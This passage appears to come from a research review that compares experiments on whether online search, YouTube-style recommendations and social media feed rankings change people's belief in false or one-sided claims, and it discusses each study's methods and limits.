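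| 5 | 1,677 | New, with searches recorded | Larger than in the other four |

The percentages are relative increases, except for the Study 2 figure. If 30 in every 100 people would have believed a false article without searching (an invented number), a 19% increase would raise that number to about 36.

Unlike the other figures Nieman Lab lists, the 17.6% is the share of people who changed from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people who had wrongly believed the article at first, 5.8% changed to the right answer. Being asked twice may lead some people to change their answer, but that wouldn't obviously push so many more of them toward the wrong one.

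In Study 5, a browser extension recorded what Google showed each person. Searching increased belief among people who got poor results (at least 10% of links from news sites that NewsGuard scored below 60), but not among people whose first ten links all came from sites scoring above 85. Together, the two groups accounted for only 42% of the judgments.

Of the people looking up a false story, 38% got at least one unreliable site near the top, compared with 15% of those looking up a true one. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" brought up an unreliable site 63% of the time, and searches for "famine" without it never did. This is a data void, because only unreliable publishers used the phrase "engineered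 famine". Iyer (2023), in *New Research Suggests Online Search Can Increase Belief in Misinformation*, adds that people with low digital literacy were more likely to get poor results.

In Study 5, Aslett and colleagues randomized whether people searched, but what people searched for determined what they found. Someone who pastes a headline into Google may already be more trusting, so the study can't prove that poor results caused the false beliefs.

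### Experiments that control the search results

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, come closer to isolating the effect of the results. In six experiments, they randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposite Google searches, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and then asked for their opinions. On all six topics, the two groups' opinions differed in the direction of their assigned searches, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). In a follow-up on caffeine, everyone saw the same results, but different groups were told they came from different queries. The groups' beliefs did not differ, so it was the results that changed people's minds, not the wording of the query.

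They also ran an experiment closer to ordinary searching, in which people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about and typed their own query. Whatever they typed, the page showed Google's results for either the item's "health benefits" or its "health risks". Among 674 people, the average rating was 4.30 after the "health benefits" results and 3.62 after the "health risks" results. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97 standard deviations, but that looks like the standard deviation of the ratings. Its test statistic implies about 0.35, which is still a clear effect from one page of results.

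None of this involved false claims. Whether caffeine is good for people has a mixed answer, and someone who reads only one side may reasonably lean that way. The assigned searches were also more one-sided than most people's. When participants wrote their own search terms, between 9% and 34% of those terms were one-sided, depending on the topic.

Elsweiler and colleagues argue that how people search matters more than whether they search. They analyzed 765 queries about false articles from Aslett and colleagues' Study 5, of which 46.3% came from people who came to believe the article. People who judged correctly made slightly more queries, 1.82 on average against 1.53, and borrowed fewer words from the headline. This supports the idea that how people search matters, but everyone in the data had searched, so the data can't show whether they would have done better without searching.

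They then gave 200 people a false article to check, most of them with one of four search tips. None of the tips significantly improved the quality of the search results. Of those advised to read all the results before writing a query, 77.8% spotted the false article, compared with 60.0% of those given no tip. The other three tip groups did worse than the group with no tip. With about 40 people in each group, these differences could all be due to chance.

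Searching had the opposite effect in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, in which 104 people watched false videos about the pandemic and then looked online for more information. Their average credibility rating for the videos' content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, apparently on a five-point scale. They already doubted the videos before they searched, which may have led them to look for rebuttals. The researchers compared each person's ratings before and after, so they can't separate the effect of searching from the effect of having more time to think.

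### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested recommendations on a website they built to look like YouTube. Participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each subsequent video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total.

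The recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers changed the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four recommended videos took the same side as the video just watched and two took the other side. In the slanted version, three took the same side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before and again right after watching, and the researchers scored the answers on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They ran three experiments with this design and analyzed data from 6,044 people.

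Slanted recommendations significantly changed opinions in only two groups, both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. A fourth experiment showed 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos instead of letting them choose. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't. But moderates who watched conservative videos ended up with different opinions from moderates who watched liberal ones, so the videos themselves could persuade people.

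Liu and colleagues expected the objection that an average of 23 minutes is too short to tell us much. They reviewed a decade of PNAS experiments that showed people something and then measured their opinions or decisions, and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. Some experiments that short have changed opinions even on entrenched issues such as immigration. Liu and colleagues' first three experiments could also reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale. They say that if slanted recommendations quickly radicalized people in general, the experiments should have detected it.

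This is a good argument against the strongest claims about YouTube, but the 23 minutes overstates the difference in what the two groups watched. Participants in both versions watched for about that long, and only the mix of videos differed. Slanted recommendations raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter to a half of one video. At under five minutes a video, the slanted version replaced roughly one to two minutes of opposing video with agreeing video, close to the 101 seconds in other experiments. The small effects are therefore better evidence about slightly shifting a list of recommendations than about watching one side for half an hour.

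Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the recommendations also did not use watch history. In the bot experiments, watch history could push related videos further toward conspiracy theories on some topics.

### Changing real feeds for weeks or months

Only one of the longer feed experiments tested belief in false claims. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment, run around the 2020 US election, in which some users' feeds left out posts by sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. According to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the experiment lasted three months and removed these posts for half of nearly 16,000 consenting users. Users in that half saw roughly 70% less from these sources. The researchers measured ten outcomes on each platform, including belief in false claims and the ability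 to tell true claims from false ones, and found no measurable effect on any of them. They found none among the heaviest consumers either, though the estimates for this group are less precise.

The result is better evidence about what a platform gains by removing such posts over a few months than about how the posts affect people who see a lot of them. Average users saw few posts from these sources, so a 70% cut removed little from most feeds. Removing false posts also doesn't necessarily undo the effect of earlier ones, because someone who came to believe a claim in 2019 may go on believing it without seeing more posts.

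Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer experiment, covering six months around the 2024 election. In a sample of 9,386 people, a browser extension reordered, added or replaced posts on Facebook, Reddit and X using one of five alternative rankings, while a control group kept the normal feeds. The outcome closest to false belief was an index of news knowledge. Even the ranking that added posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed, did not measurably improve it. Averaged over all five, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of the gap in feelings toward the two parties.

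Stray and colleagues argue that effects of this size matter because a platform could apply such a ranking to everyone indefinitely, and 1.5 points is about how much American polarization has been rising every two and a half years. They also expect a larger effect if a platform made the change itself, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and creators had no reason to adapt to it. These are fair points about hostility, but they don't apply to news knowledge, which didn't change.

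Feeds can change opinions, however. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people's opinions more conservative. An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be conservative, and that users then changed whom they followed. If so, part of the effect builds up over weeks through people's own choices, and a single laboratory session would miss it.

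### Comparing search with feeds

None of these experiments showed some people a false claim in search results and others the same claim in a feed. Aslett and colleagues came nearest to combining the two, because they gave people a false article, much as a feed might, before anyone searched. Their experiments measure how searching affects belief in a claim people have already seen, but not how many people would have believed it if they had first found it through search.

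The measured effects are far larger for search. Leung and Urminsky found gaps of 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, 10 to 50 times the change in hostility that Stray and colleagues found. But in the search experiments, people saw a page of results leaning one way on a question they had just been asked to think about, and then gave their opinion. In the feed experiments, researchers changed only some of the hundreds of posts people saw and surveyed them weeks later. Searchers' changed opinions might also fade within a week, which none of the search experiments tested.

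A direct test could build on the food experiment. Researchers could ask people what health question they have, randomly show them the same false video either at the top of the results for their query or on a mock homepage, and ask them about its claim a month later. The test would also need people who had never wondered about the question, since only a feed is likely to reach them.

### Who and what the experiments leave out

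General samples include few people who already lean toward false claims. In Chen and colleagues' browsing records, 0.6% of participants were heavy viewers of extremist channels. At that rate, the 8,883 people Liu and colleagues recruited would include about 53 such viewers, spread across four experiments and several versions of each. Liu and colleagues accept that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group. They also had trouble recruiting enough people for sessions this long, and think smaller effects may never be detectable in controlled experiments.

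None of these experiments recorded health behavior either, such as whether anyone got vaccinated, delayed treatment or bought a false remedy. Liu and colleagues avoided vaccine skepticism partly because recommending such videos to people raises ethical problems. Researchers can more easily justify removing false posts, as in the Facebook and Instagram experiment, but that design measures the benefit of removal better than the harm of exposure. Small changes in belief may also matter more for some decisions than for others. A parent who is already hesitating might put off a child's vaccination after becoming slightly more worried, a change that would barely affect an average on an opinion scale.
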